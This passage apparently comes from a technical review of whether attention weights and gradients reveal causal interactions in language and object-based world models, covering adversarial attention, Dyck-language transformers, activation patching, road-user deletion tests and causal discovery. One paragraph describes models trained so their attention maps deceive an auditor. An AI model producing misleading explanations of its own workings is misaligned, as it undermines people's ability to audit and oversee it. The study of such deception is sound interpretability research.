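Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations that Jain and Wallace had found but objected to their search for alternative weights. A network computes its attention weights using parameters trained jointly with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace instead chose new weights separately for each text, so they hadn't shown that any trained model would produce such weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can provide one explanation without providing the only one,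 so finding a second explanation doesn't make the first false.

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests for the same kind of recurrent model. In the first, they trained the model with equal weights on all words, because attention that contributes nothing can't explain much. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect classifier, fell from 0.775 to 0.706 for diabetes and from 0.902 to 0.879 for long movie reviews. For sorting news articles, it fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. They concluded that the news tasks were useless for the debate and dropped them.

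The second test retrained the model from eight random starting points to see how much the attention weights varied by chance. The weights were surprisingly stable on short movie-review excerpts. For patients without diabetes, they varied so much that Jain and Wallace's alternative weights looked less remarkable.

The third test gives the weights to a much simpler network that processes each word separately. If the weights identify useful words, they should help this network too. The fourth test trains a complete adversary, a model $a$ that copies the predictions of the original model $b$ while making its attention as different as possible:

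$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b) .$$

The first term measures the distance between the predictions $\hat y$, the second measures the distance between the attention weights $\alpha$, and $\lambda$ sets how much the second counts. Unlike Jain and Wallace's search, this method requires one set of parameters to produce the alternative weights for every text. The next table shows the F1 score of the simple network with attention weights from four sources.

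| Task | Equal weights | Its own learned weights | Original model's weights | Adversary's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.404 | 0.699 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Type of anemia | 0.873 | 0.920 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Short review excerpts | 0.812 | 0.817 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| Long movie reviews | 0.863 | 0.888 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

Attention clearly passed the third test, because in all four tasks the original weights helped the simple network more than weights it learned itself. The result of the fourth test was mixed. Adversaries existed, but their weights worked poorly in the simple network on every task except anemia. On long movie reviews, one adversary had an F1 score of 0.905, as good as the original model, although its weights differed from the original ones by 0.615 out of a possible 0.693.

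*Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) describes models trained to keep their attention off a chosen set of words. Like Wiegreffe and Pinter, the paper dismisses alternative weights that no model produces. But its own models do produce their misleading weights, so their attention maps could deceive an auditor.

Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply is of limited help to someone who wants a causal graph. Under any chosen definition, ball A either affects ball B at a given moment or doesn't. If two equally accurate models have attention maps that differ on this, each map may be faithful to its own model, but they can't both be right about the table. Wiegreffe and Pinter write that their adversaries should give pause to anyone looking for one true, faithful interpretation. Their third test also favors any input that is useful for prediction, whether or not it is a cause. On the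 leaning table, C's path would pass the test because it helps predict B's.

Their objection to detached weights does apply to world models. Inserting arbitrary attention weights into a trained world model mostly tests how it handles weights it never produces itself. A fairer test is to move or remove an object in the input and let the model compute new weights.

### Balanced brackets

Wen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, extended the question to transformers with a task whose structure is completely known. The model reads a string of brackets of several types and predicts the next one. After "([]", for example, the only closing bracket allowed is ")". The strings belong to a bounded Dyck language, in which brackets must match and only a limited number can be open at once. The natural method is to keep a stack of open brackets, so one would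 expect each position to attend mostly to the last bracket still open.

Wen and colleagues analyzed transformers with two layers in which the first layer gives each bracket a vector $e$ that depends only on its type and depth of nesting. They proved that a model that predicts optimally at every length must satisfy a *balance condition*. For every matching pair of brackets and any two closing brackets, with vectors $e_1$ and $e_2$,

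$$(e_{\text{open}} - e_{\text{close}})^\top\, W_K^\top W_Q\, (e_1 - e_2) = 0 ,$$

where $W_K$ and $W_Q$ are the second layer's key and query matrices. In other words, the difference between the attention scores of an opening bracket and its partner must be the same for every closing bracket that receives their content. The ratio of their two weights is then constant too, so the network can choose values for which the two contributions always cancel. They ought to cancel because a matched pair has no bearing on what comes next.

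Wen and colleagues prove that the balance condition is necessary by inserting the same matched pair into a string repeatedly. If each copy left even a small residue in the update, enough copies would outweigh everything else. The normalization step after attention would then shrink the information about the open bracket to nothing, and the prediction would fail. They also prove a looser version for models that are only nearly optimal on strings of limited length, and they construct networks for which the balance condition is sufficient for optimal prediction.

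The condition says almost nothing about which brackets get large weights. Even uniform attention satisfies it, because all scores are then equal and their differences are zero. Suppose that "(" has the value vector $a$, "[" has $b$ and "]" has $-b$. After "([]", equal weights give

$$\tfrac13 a + \tfrac13 b - \tfrac13 b = \tfrac13 a ,$$

if we ignore the extra starting token that the model also needs. Normalization restores the length of the vector, and the feed-forward network can tell that "(" is still open. The prediction is right, although the bracket that determines it has the same weight as the two that don't matter. Wen and colleagues proved that a transformer with uniform attention can handle strings of any length, and when they trained models with fixed uniform weights, accuracy exceeded 99 percent.

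Ordinary training might still favor the natural pattern. To test this, the researchers trained two-layer models with one head per layer on strings with two bracket types and up to four open brackets. All the models predicted closing brackets with at least 97 percent accuracy, but their attention patterns typically didn't follow the stack. Attention maps from models that differed only in their random starting point were nearly as different from each other as random maps. For a string of 16 brackets, the squared difference between two models' maps, summed over all entries, averaged 2.20 with position information and 2.27 without it, compared with 2.85 for random maps.

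When Wen and colleagues fixed the first layer so that it supplied only type and depth, the difference dropped to 0.24. Clean inputs can apparently make attention much more reproducible. But with other fixed first layers and learning rates, the patterns varied and most still didn't match the stack. Agreement between training runs therefore doesn't guarantee that a pattern reflects the task.

Wen and colleagues found that balance, which depends on the scores, values and normalization together, was a better guide to performance than the attention weights alone. On strings of 400 to 500 brackets, about 16 times the length of the training strings, models that violated the balance condition less were more accurate. Adding a penalty that encouraged balance improved accuracy further.

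### Patterns that predict what a model will do

Attention patterns can still be informative when they aren't the mechanism. *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation* (Kaufmann, Li and colleagues, 2024) used another bracket task to show that observing attention can predict how small transformers behave on unfamiliar data. The same team's longer study, *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025), covers 270 models.

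The models had to decide whether a string of brackets was valid. Two rules fit the training data perfectly, one requiring equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and the other requiring proper nesting. The string "())(" satisfies only the first. It has two brackets of each kind, but by the third position closing brackets outnumber opening ones, which Li and colleagues call a violation. During training, they never showed the models strings that satisfied only one rule.

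In some heads, the weights separated violating positions from all others on at least 80 percent of the relevant familiar strings. Models with at least one such head were more likely to follow the nesting rule on unfamiliar strings. Similarly, among 79 small language models that turned statements into questions, those with heads that focused on the main clause's auxiliary verb were more likely to move the right verb in unfamiliar sentences.

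Li and colleagues then replaced all attention in the bracket models with uniform attention. As expected, models whose heads had focused on violations in the unfamiliar strings followed the nesting rule less often, but models whose heads had focused on the non-violating positions followed it more often. The latter heads were a sign that a model had learned nesting, but they interfered with applying the rule. In the language models, removing the predictive pattern changed almost nothing.

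The same replacement lowered accuracy on familiar strings by an average of only 0.6 percent, and its effects on familiar and unfamiliar strings had a correlation of just 0.24. Li and colleagues suspect that backup mechanisms compensate on familiar data. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) traces how the 2019 dispute moved researchers from viewing attention maps to removing heads. It also raises the same difficulty, that if two heads do the same job, removing them one at a time makes both look unimportant.

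In an object-based model, heads that focus on approaching balls could indicate that the model has learned about collisions, even if those heads don't pass on information about the collision. Confirming this would require many trained models whose behavior is known, which an engineer with only one driving planner doesn't have.

### Patching a layer to find out what it carries

*Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes* (Mohammadpour and Franke, 2026) examines a case with a known confounder. The data consist of groups of three symbols, one for a parent variable that is plus or minus and two for its children. Each child copies the parent's value with a probability of 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9. The symbols appear in random order, so their positions don't reveal which is the parent. The children predict each other although neither affects the other.

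Mohammadpour and Franke trained 45 transformers with two layers and one head per layer, then used *activation patching* to find out which layer mattered. The method has three steps:

1. They run the model on a base sequence and on a donor sequence. The final group of symbols is the same in both except for its last observed symbol.
2. They run the base sequence again, but replace one layer's attention output at that last symbol with the output from the donor run.
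3. They measure how far this moves the model's scores for the next symbol towards the donor's scores.

If $\ell$ is the list of scores, the recovery is

$$R = \frac{\langle \ell_{\text{patch}} - \ell_{\text{base}},\; \ell_{\text{donor}} - \ell_{\text{base}} \rangle}{\lVert \ell_{\text{donor}} - \ell_{\text{base}} \rVert^2} .$$

The recovery is 0 if the patch has no effect and 1 if it reproduces the whole difference between the base and donor runs. For example, if a score is 1 in the base run, 3 in the donor run and 2 in the patched run, the recovery is 0.5.

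In every model, one layer had concentrated attention and the other spread its attention widely. Patching the concentrated layer alone recovered as much as patching both, and the other layer contributed almost nothing. The residual connection accounted for the rest, with a recovery of 0.469. The shape of the attention patterns correctly indicated which of the two layers contributed more to the recovery.

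The attention weights in the working layer didn't show which symbol was the parent, because they depended only on position. After that layer, the model's internal vector was close to an equal average of the two symbols seen so far. Yet when those symbols were the parent and one child, flipping the parent's value changed the predicted probabilities for the other child by 0.56 on average, close to the correct 0.60, while flipping the first child's value made no difference beyond the model's ordinary error.

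The model thus distinguished a cause from a merely correlated symbol, but it encoded this information in the vectors that represent the symbols, not in the attention weights. Mohammadpour and Franke also changed the internal vector along the direction that represented the parent's value. The predictions for the parent and the unseen child both shifted roughly as probability theory requires.

They distinguish causality *within the model* from causality *behind the data*, which correspond to this reference's two questions about a weight. In their view, earlier results such as Nichani and colleagues' proof combine the two, because those settings are designed so that attention that tracks positions matches the true process.

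### From words to objects

Some of the evidence against attention as an explanation in text models applies less to objects. If each token starts with one ball's position and velocity, no recurrent network has mixed information between tokens before the first attention layer. That layer is closer to the text models that process each word separately, where attention did fairly well as an explanation. Later layers and slots from an image encoder again mix information from different objects.

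A world model also has less freedom to exchange one set of weights for another. Two sets of weights $\alpha$ and $\alpha'$ give the same update only if

$$\sum_j (\alpha_j - \alpha'_j)\, v_j = 0 .$$

When each $v_j$ is a single number and there are three or more words, other weights can always produce the same update, as long as the original weights are positive. But if five balls have linearly independent 50-dimensional value vectors, only one set of weights produces the layer's update. This rules out exact substitutes like those Jain and Wallace found, unless the difference in the update has no effect on the model's output. It doesn't rule out a second trained model with different value vectors and a different attention map, and both Wen and colleagues and the experiments with trained adversaries produced such models.

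Retraining is therefore a useful check for world models too. If it produces equally accurate models that give ball B's largest weight to different balls, the weights can't all identify what is about to hit B. Agreement would be better evidence that they do, but the models might agree because they all learned to use C's path on the same leaning table.

Redundancy probably also matters less for objects than for text. A long review may contain a dozen negative words, any of which would be enough to classify it as negative, while a resting ball usually moves because one particular ball hits it. Removing that ball should change any accurate model's prediction, so a removal test gives a clearer result.

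Physical scenes also let researchers compare attention with known interactions, because a physics simulator can record which balls collided. The 2019 text studies could compare attention only with other measurements of the same model, since nobody knows the true influence of each word on the sentiment of a review. Jain and Wallace cautioned against treating those measurements as ground truth.

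## When a model relies on objects that are not causes

If a method could show exactly how much a model's prediction for each object depends on every other object, we would no longer need premises 1 and 2, which connect attention weights to the network's arithmetic. But the result would match the true causal graph only if premises 3 and 4 held, and both can fail in very simple scenes. Premise 3 is that a trained model attends only to what it needs for its predictions, and premise 4 is that what it needs to predict an outcome is what causes that outcome.

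### Four scenes

Two cars wait side by side at a traffic light that is missing from the model's input. When the light turns green, the left car usually starts a moment sooner. Its movement is the best available sign that the right car will move, so an accurate model has to use it. If somebody clamped the left car's wheels, the right car would still leave on green, but the model would predict that it stays. The light is a confounder because it prompts both cars to move. Accurate prediction depends on the left car, as premise 3 requires, but the left car isn't a cause of the right car's movement, so premise 4 fails.

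Premise 4 can also fail when an effect reveals its cause. In Pong, the paddles follow the ball. A single frame shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving. If a paddle is trailing just below the ball's height, the ball is probably on its way up. The paddle helps predict the ball's next position even when it is too far away to touch the ball. A world model can use the earlier effects of something it doesn't observe, here the ball's velocity, although it can't use the later effects of the state it is predicting.

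In the third scene, one program drives two robot arms through identical motions. The left arm pushes a block, and the right arm moves through empty air. If $l$ and $r$ are the arms' positions and the block's next position is always 7 centimeters ahead of the left arm, then

$$\hat b = w\,l + (1-w)\,r + 7$$

is a perfect prediction for every $w$, because $l = r$ in all the recorded data. The derivative with respect to the left arm is $w$, so a model with $w = 1$ relies on the true cause and a model with $w = 0$ relies entirely on the arm that touches nothing. The prediction error doesn't favor either. A penalty on the squares of the weights, which is common in training, favors $w = 0.5$. A penalty on their absolute sizes is the same for every $w$ between 0 and 1, so even a preference for sparse connections might not find the right arrow.

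In the last scene, a model can rely on an object that is not a cause even without a correlation. A chair in the corner of the robot's room is 3 meters from the wall in every recording. A network could add $5\,(d - 3)$ to its prediction for the block, where $d$ is the chair's distance from the wall. The term is always zero in training, so it doesn't affect the prediction error, and minimizing that error need not remove it. If somebody moves the chair 10 centimeters farther from the wall, the predicted position of the block moves by half a meter. Premise 3 fails here, as it can with the robot arms, because the model uses an object that it doesn't need.

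None of these models would look faulty on new data recorded under the same conditions. *Causal Attention for Unbiased Visual Recognition* (2021) describes a similar problem in image recognition. On images unlike the training data, classifiers with attention did worse than those without it. The paper attributes this to confounding, and the gap was larger when the training data contained few examples of an object in an unusual setting.

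### Deleting road users that did not matter

If an object has no effect on an outcome, a model that relies only on causes should be just as accurate after we delete that object. *Causal Agents* (Roelofs, Sun and colleagues, 2022) applied this test to models that predict the path of a self-driving car.

The test used the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which contains recordings of real traffic, so no simulator could supply the true causes. Instead, five people watched each 20-second recording and marked every vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian that influenced the car. They marked doubtful cases as causes, and one person's vote was enough for a road user to count, because missing a real cause would harm the test more than including a false one. About 24 percent of the causes had only one vote. The labelers did not have to consider chains of influence, so in a queue of cars they were expected to mark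 only the one directly ahead. On average, 13 percent of the road users in a scene counted as causes, and their average distance from the car was 28 meters, compared with 49 meters for all road users.

Roelofs and colleagues preferred human labels to automatic tests that remove one road user at a time, because such tests can miss overdetermined causes. If two pedestrians are blocking the road, removing either one leaves it blocked, so the test would miss both.

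They then deleted every road user that nobody had marked. Each model predicts six paths, and its error is the average distance between the true path and the closest of the six. The table shows this error in meters before and after the deletion. The fourth column gives the average size of the change per scene, whether the error rose or fell, and the last column gives that change as a share of the original error.

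| Model | Error before | Error after | Change per scene | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPath++ (recurrent network) | 0.376 | 0.395 | 0.141 | 37.5% |
| SceneTransformer | 0.250 | 0.265 | 0.067 | 26.8% |
| Wayformer (transformer) | 0.393 | 0.406 | 0.101 | 25.7% |

The average error rose only slightly because the predictions improved in about 43 percent of scenes. The error hardly changed in most scenes, but in a few it shifted by more than a meter, sometimes by as much as eight. In one scene, SceneTransformer no longer predicted the right turn that the car made. The recurrent network was the most sensitive of the three models, so the problem isn't unique to attention.

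The models responded more strongly to causes than to other road users. When Roelofs and colleagues deleted all the causes, the error changed by 0.145 meters on average across models, compared with 0.051 meters when they deleted the same number of other road users. Premise 4 is therefore partly true, as a tendency. But a typical scene contains many more non-causes than causes, and deleting all the non-causes changed the error by 0.131 meters, nearly as much as deleting all the causes.

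These changes don't prove that the models had learned false links. Roelofs and colleagues point out that nearly empty roads may be rare in the training data, so a model might fail on them because they are unfamiliar. Consistent with this, deleting more road users changed the predictions more. Some predictions broke the rules of the road after the deletion, which suggests that the models had been using other vehicles to work out where the road was. The models also received a detailed map, so the vehicles were redundant, like the second robot arm. However, models that had overfitted their training data were more sensitive to the deletions, which is evidence for false links.

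Training on scenes with deletions helped a little. Roelofs and colleagues randomly deleted stationary road users while training a version of MultiPath++ that predicts the paths of many road users. The model's relative change fell from 25.1 to 22.3 percent, and its error on the original scenes fell from 0.900 to 0.819 meters. In a separate experiment, they deleted road users that the labelers had left unmarked, and the relative change fell only from 38.0 to 37.0 percent. Adding more ordinary training data also made the models less sensitive.

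### The same test with a sparse transformer

Lei and colleagues ran this test on SPARTAN, the world model whose mask can switch off connections between objects, and on an ordinary transformer. They tested both models on a version of Pong, on CREATE (a two-dimensional physics simulation with balls, ladders and cannons), and on the Waymo recordings with the labels from Roelofs and colleagues. The table shows the percentage change in prediction error when they deleted objects that were not causes.

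| Model | Pong | CREATE | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 1,140.2 | 138.2 | 32.8 |
| Transformer limited to nearby objects | – | – | 25.5 |
| Model with one fixed causal graph | 22.2 | 73.6 | – |
| SPARTAN | 24.5 | 28.6 | 13.9 |

The ordinary transformer and SPARTAN predicted the original traffic scenes almost equally well, with average errors of 0.51 and 0.52, but the ordinary transformer was more than twice as sensitive to irrelevant vehicles. The models' similar accuracy despite this difference is direct evidence against premise 3.

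Restricting attention to nearby vehicles helped, but less than the learned mask did. Distance is an imperfect guide because a vehicle far ahead in the same lane may matter while a close one in the opposite lane does not. The fixed graph did slightly better than SPARTAN in Pong, where the true interactions hardly change over time, but much worse in CREATE, where they change often.

The figure of 1,140 percent for Pong probably overstates the ordinary transformer's reliance on false causes. A game of Pong always has the same objects, so the transformer was never trained to predict with one missing. Deleting an object also raises the softmax weights on the others. SPARTAN avoids this when its mask has already excluded the object. The number of vehicles varies between traffic scenes, so deleting some vehicles is less unusual, and the gap between the two models is smaller there.

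### When learning to predict is enough

The best counterevidence comes from time series. In *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, Wang, Wang and Huang (2026) prove that under certain conditions a model that predicts well enough contains the true causal graph, even though nobody trained it to find causes. They read the graph from gradients instead of attention weights.

Their data consist of several variables measured at regular time steps. Each variable gets its value from

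$$X_{i,t} = f_i\big(\mathrm{Pa}(i,t),\, U_t,\, N_{i,t}\big),$$

where $\mathrm{Pa}(i,t)$ are its parents among the earlier measurements, $U_t$ contains unrecorded influences and $N_{i,t}$ is independent noise. The lagged causal graph has an arrow from variable $j$ to variable $i$ at lag $\ell$ if the value of $j$ from $\ell$ steps earlier is one of the parents. Wang and colleagues make four main assumptions:

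1. *Conditional exogeneity.* Once we know a variable's parents, its unrecorded influences are independent of all the other recorded inputs. Hidden variables may exist, but they may not link the variable to anything that isn't a parent.
2. *No instantaneous effects.* Every cause acts at least one time step before its effect.
3. *Coverage.* The model's input goes back far enough to include all the parents.
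4. *Faithfulness.* Effects never cancel so exactly that a true cause looks irrelevant.

They also require the distributions to be smooth and the inputs to vary over a full range of combinations. Under these conditions, an arrow from $j$ to $i$ at lag $\ell$ exists exactly when

$$H^{\ell}_{j,i} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p(X_{i,t} \mid X_{<t})}{\partial x_{j,t-\ell}}\right)^{2}\right] > 0 .$$

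The formula measures how strongly the whole predicted distribution for $i$ responds to a small change in one earlier value, averaged over the data. If the average is zero, the derivative is zero almost everywhere, so the distribution doesn't depend on that value once we know all the others. Conditional exogeneity guarantees that the average is zero for every variable that isn't a parent, and faithfulness guarantees that it is nonzero for every parent. When the noise is normally distributed with a constant variance $\sigma^2$, the formula reduces to the average squared gradient of the best prediction, divided by $\sigma^2$.

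The theorem is about the true distribution, so any model that has learned this distribution can be used. Wang and colleagues chose transformers because they handle many variables and long histories well. They trained the transformers on ordinary next-value prediction, then applied layer-wise relevance propagation, a gradient-based method that traces a prediction back to its inputs. They averaged the absolute relevance scores over the data and kept the highest-scoring candidates for each variable as its parents.

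In simulations with 10 to 50 variables and an average of three direct causes per variable, this procedure matched or outperformed standard methods of causal discovery overall. It did especially well with many variables and long delays. Some standard methods needed less data when the equations were linear, while the transformer kept improving as the data grew from 50,000 samples to a million.

The results were more mixed on CausalTime, a benchmark based on real air-quality, traffic and medical data. The table shows the AUROC (0.5 is chance) for some of the methods Wang and colleagues compared.

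| Method | Air quality | Traffic | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients of a transformer | 0.866 | 0.703 | 0.724 |
| Gradients of a small feed-forward network | 0.913 | 0.635 | 0.872 |
| JRNGC-F, a neural network with a penalty on its Jacobian | 0.928 | 0.729 | 0.754 |
| CUTS+ | 0.893 | 0.618 | 0.820 |
| PCMCI, based on independence tests | 0.527 | 0.542 | 0.699 |
| Granger test | 0.454 | 0.419 | 0.574 |

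The transformer clearly beat the older statistical methods on air quality and traffic, but JRNGC-F beat it on all three datasets, and the small feed-forward network, which has no attention, beat it on two. Wang and colleagues had simplified the transformer for this benchmark. It had one layer and one head, received all the variables together as a vector, and was trained with a sparsity penalty on its gradients. Since the variables had no separate tokens, no attention weight could have shown which one affected which.

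In the simulations, Wang and colleagues compared gradients with raw attention weights. Attention revealed little about the causal structure in four-layer transformers. In one-layer transformers, the graphs from attention were much more accurate and closer to those from gradients. But when the researchers used gradients, the deeper models recovered nonlinear and long-range effects better. The extra layers thus improved what the models learned but made it harder to see in the attention weights.

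Wang and colleagues also checked the gradients against interventions. They shifted each input by one standard deviation and measured the average change in the prediction. The two measures were "highly correlated", and agreed most closely in the linear case, where the model had learned the causal structure more accurately. But these interventions changed the model's inputs, not the system that produced the data. The agreement is good evidence that gradients describe what the model uses. It doesn't by itself show that the model uses actual causes, because in the traffic light scene the left car would have a large effect by both measures.

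Wang and colleagues tested Chronos-2, a large pretrained forecasting model, on linear data it had not been trained on. Its forecasts were good but not perfect, and the causal graph derived from its gradients was noticeably worse than we would expect from forecasts that good. Further training on this data improved both the forecasts and the graph.

### Why scenes of objects break the conditions

*Hidden variables* are the most common problem. On the leaning table, suppose the slope adds a sideways drift that varies between games with a variance of 1. Ball C's measured drift $c$ equals this drift plus noise with a variance of 0.25. Ball B hasn't moved yet, so its own path says nothing about the slope. If everything is normally distributed, the best prediction of B's drift is

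$$\hat b = \frac{1}{1 + 0.25}\, c = 0.8\,c .$$

The squared gradient is 0.64, so the procedure draws an arrow from C to B, and more data would only make that arrow more certain. The slope causes this error because it persists, which makes C's past motion useful for predicting B's. A draft that changed at random at every time step would not cause it, because C's past motion would carry no information about the next gust. In the simulations of Wang and colleagues, accuracy fell as they added hidden variables, but they could recover much of the loss by passing the transformer's graph to a discovery algorithm that allows for hidden causes.

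*Contact* can violate the second assumption. At ten frames per second, a ball rolling at two meters per second moves 20 centimeters between frames. In that time it could hit a second ball, which hits a third. The model then receives the first ball's position followed by the third ball's motion, and the gradient produces a direct arrow between two balls that never touched. Wang and colleagues treat effects within a time step as a kind of hidden common cause and again suggest correcting the graph with a second algorithm.

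Contact can also violate the smoothness condition. Suppose a lamp is bright whenever a robot's hand is below a certain height and dim otherwise. A tiny movement of the hand doesn't change the brightness unless the hand is exactly at that height. The average squared derivative is therefore zero, even though the hand completely controls the lamp.

*Deterministic motion* creates the redundancy of the two robot arms. Their positions always lie on the line $l = r$, so the data contain no case in which one arm moves and the other stays still. The theorem excludes such data by requiring the inputs to vary over a full range of combinations. Even a single ball can cause this problem. If it rolls at a constant speed and the model receives its last three positions, then

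$$x_t = 2x_{t-1} - x_{t-2} = x_{t-1} + x_{t-2} - x_{t-3},$$

and the two formulas predict equally well with different gradients.

A small random difference between the two arms' positions makes the answer unique in principle. Suppose that difference has a standard deviation of 0.01 centimeters, and the noise in the block's position has a standard deviation of 0.1 centimeters. Relying entirely on the wrong arm then raises the expected squared error from 0.0100 to 0.0101. A linear regression would need about 400 recorded steps to reduce the standard error of the left arm's weight to half the weight's true value of 1. A large network has to learn this one percent improvement among many others, and training may stop before it does.

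Even if all the assumptions held, the theorem would recover the global graph, which connects nearly every pair of balls, because the score is an average over the whole dataset. People usually want an attention map to show the local graph. One can calculate the gradient at a single moment, but the theorem doesn't cover that. Wang and colleagues simulated systems whose graph changes over time, with up to ten long segments, each with its own graph. They needed much more data when there were more segments, and they suspect that models rely on spurious correlations when data are scarce. On a billiard table, the local graph may change several times in a second.

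### Two tables with the same recordings

Hidden variables set a limit that no way of reading a model can overcome. Suppose B's drift on the leaning table is the drift from the slope plus noise with a variance of 0.05. Now imagine a level table on which C affects B through a hidden magnet. C's drift has a variance of 1.25, and B's drift is

$$b = 0.8\,c + \text{noise with a variance of } 0.25 .$$

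On both tables, B's drift has a variance of 1.05 and a covariance of 1 with C's. If the drifts are normally distributed, recordings from the two tables are statistically identical. The same set of recordings could have come from either table, and a network trained on it from the same starting point ends up with the same parameters. It therefore has the same attention weights, gradients and responses to deleted objects. Yet changing C's drift by hand would change B's path on the table with the magnet but not on the leaning table.

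Recordings alone can be enough to tell the two tables apart if they include the right variables. If someone measures the slope and adds it to the input, C no longer helps predict B on the leaning table, so a well-trained model does not need C there, but C still helps on the level table with the magnet. Recordings can also be used to determine the direction of an arrow when every cause comes before its effect, and to rule out an arrow when the assumptions of Wang and colleagues hold.

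If the slope isn't measured, someone has to intervene by setting C's drift at random in every game. C's motion then no longer reveals the slope, and a model trained on those games would learn a coefficient of 0 on the leaning table and 0.8 on the table with the magnet. Roelofs and colleagues also added information that the recordings lack, by deleting labeled road users during training. Human labelers had decided that a particular vehicle made no difference, so the network had to predict the same path with and without it.

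## Detecting interactions by counterfactual perturbation

The most direct way to find out whether ball A affects ball B is to change A and see what happens to B. On a real table, this would require two shots that are identical except for that change, which is impossible in practice. Researchers therefore usually make the change inside a dynamics model, a network that predicts the next state of every object, and compare its predictions with and without the change. This avoids having to interpret attention weights, but it measures what the model's predictions depend on, so it finds the true causes only if the model relies on them.

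Perturbations can range from shifting one object slightly to removing several at once. Large changes can reveal effects that small ones miss, but they also move the input further from the model's training data.

### Derivatives of a dynamics model

Hu, Stone and colleagues (2023), in *ELDEN*, make the smallest possible change. They apply the but-for test, varying A only near its actual state. Object $i$ then affects object $j$ if

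$$\left| \frac{\partial p(s'_j \mid s, a)}{\partial s_i} \right| \ge \epsilon ,$$

where $s'_j$ is the state that $j$ actually reached, $p$ is the probability that the model gave to it, $s$ and $a$ are the present state and action, and $\epsilon$ is a threshold.

Ordinary training doesn't produce clean derivatives. As in the earlier example of the chair in the corner, a network can make its prediction depend on an irrelevant object and pay no price as long as that object never moves. Hu and colleagues add a price to the training loss:

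$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \hat p(s'_j) + \lambda \sum_{i,j} \left| \frac{\partial \hat p(s'_j)}{\partial s_i} \right| .$$

The first term rewards accurate predictions. The second penalizes every dependence on an input, so a dependence remains only if it improves the prediction enough to outweigh the penalty. The penalty discourages dependence on the chair, but it wouldn't help with the two robot arms that always move together, since the model has to depend on at least one of them and neither term favors the right one.

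Some variables are discrete. A stove, for example, is either on or off, so the derivative with respect to its switch is undefined. For environments with such variables, Hu and colleagues blend pairs of recorded steps, for example 70 percent of one and 30 percent of another, and blend the outcomes in the same proportions. The network then learns to make predictions for a stove that is 30 percent on. This state has no physical meaning, but training on it makes it possible to take a derivative with respect to the switch.

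They tested the method in three simulated households, in which an agent thaws food, washes a car or cooks with a robot arm. At most 3 percent of the object pairs interacted at any moment. The table shows how well the derivatives separated these pairs from the rest, measured by AUROC (0.5 is chance).

| Training | Thawing | Car wash | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| No blending, no penalty | 0.48 | 0.44 | – |
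| No penalty | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Best penalty | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.66 |

Without either addition, the derivatives of a trained network were no better than guessing. The additions helped a lot in two of the three environments. However, the best $\lambda$ differed by a factor of 100 between environments, and the largest value tested lowered the kitchen score to 0.55.

The choice of threshold $\epsilon$ also matters. Hu and colleagues found that an unsuitable value could make an agent that relied on the method fail completely. The formula may be partly responsible. For a continuous state, $p$ is the height of a bell curve, and shifting the curve's center changes the height at a fixed point by at most $0.24/\sigma^2$ per unit, where $\sigma$ is the curve's spread. This maximum is 24 for a spread of 0.1 and 2,420 for a spread of 0.01, although A may move the predicted center by the same amount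 in both cases. If the observed state is exactly at the center, the derivative is zero no matter how strongly A affects B. Wang and colleagues, who recovered causal graphs from the gradients of forecasting models, avoid this last problem by averaging squared derivatives over all the data, but that average can only give a global graph.

Hu and colleagues use the graph to guide an agent's exploration. They train several dynamics models and reward the agent for reaching states where the models disagree about which objects affect which. In three of four test environments, theirs was the only method whose agent learned to complete the task. Someone who only wants to interpret a model could use the same disagreement as the retraining check described earlier for attention maps.

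### Varying what the agent does

A derivative also misses a ball that is a tenth of a millimeter short of contact. Finding that kind of influence takes a larger change, and there is one variable that an experimenter can change as much as they like, the agent's own action. Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius (2021), in *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, use this to measure when a robot has control over an object. Their measure, causal action influence, is

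$$C^j(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\Big[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big( p(s'_j \mid s, a)\,\big\|\, p(s'_j \mid s) \big) \Big] .$$

The first distribution predicts object $j$'s next state after one particular action. The second averages this prediction over actions drawn at random from $\pi$. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart the two distributions are, and the whole expression equals the conditional mutual information between the action and the object's next state.

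If the robot's hand is out of reach of a block, every action leads to the same prediction and the influence is zero. If half the actions push the block clearly away and half leave it alone, the influence is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. If only one action in a hundred reaches the block, the influence drops to 0.06, even though that one action has as much effect as before.

To estimate the influence, Seitzer and colleagues train a network that predicts a normal distribution for the object's next state from the present state and an action. They then sample actions, obtain a prediction for each, and compute how much the predictions differ from their average. A small sample can miss rare effects. If one in a hundred actions reaches the block, there is a 53 percent chance that 64 random actions all miss it.

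Random actions protect the measure from confounders. On the leaning table, the slope bends C's path, so the path reveals the slope, but no hidden variable can affect an action chosen by a random number generator. Seitzer and colleagues also prove that the distribution of actions doesn't matter, as long as every action has some chance of being chosen. If the object's next state doesn't depend on the action under such a policy, the agent has no influence under any policy. If it does depend on the action under any policy at all, the agent has influence. In practice the protection is incomplete because the network learns mostly from actions that weren't random. Seitzer and colleagues acknowledge that this can bias the network, but it performed better when they trained it on all the data.

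The measure applies to situations, not single actions. Suppose the hand is next to the block and moves away. A different action would have moved the block, so under the but-for test, moving away is a cause of the block staying still. Every action available in that state counts as a cause in this way. Seitzer and colleagues therefore ask only whether the agent is in control of the object at that moment.

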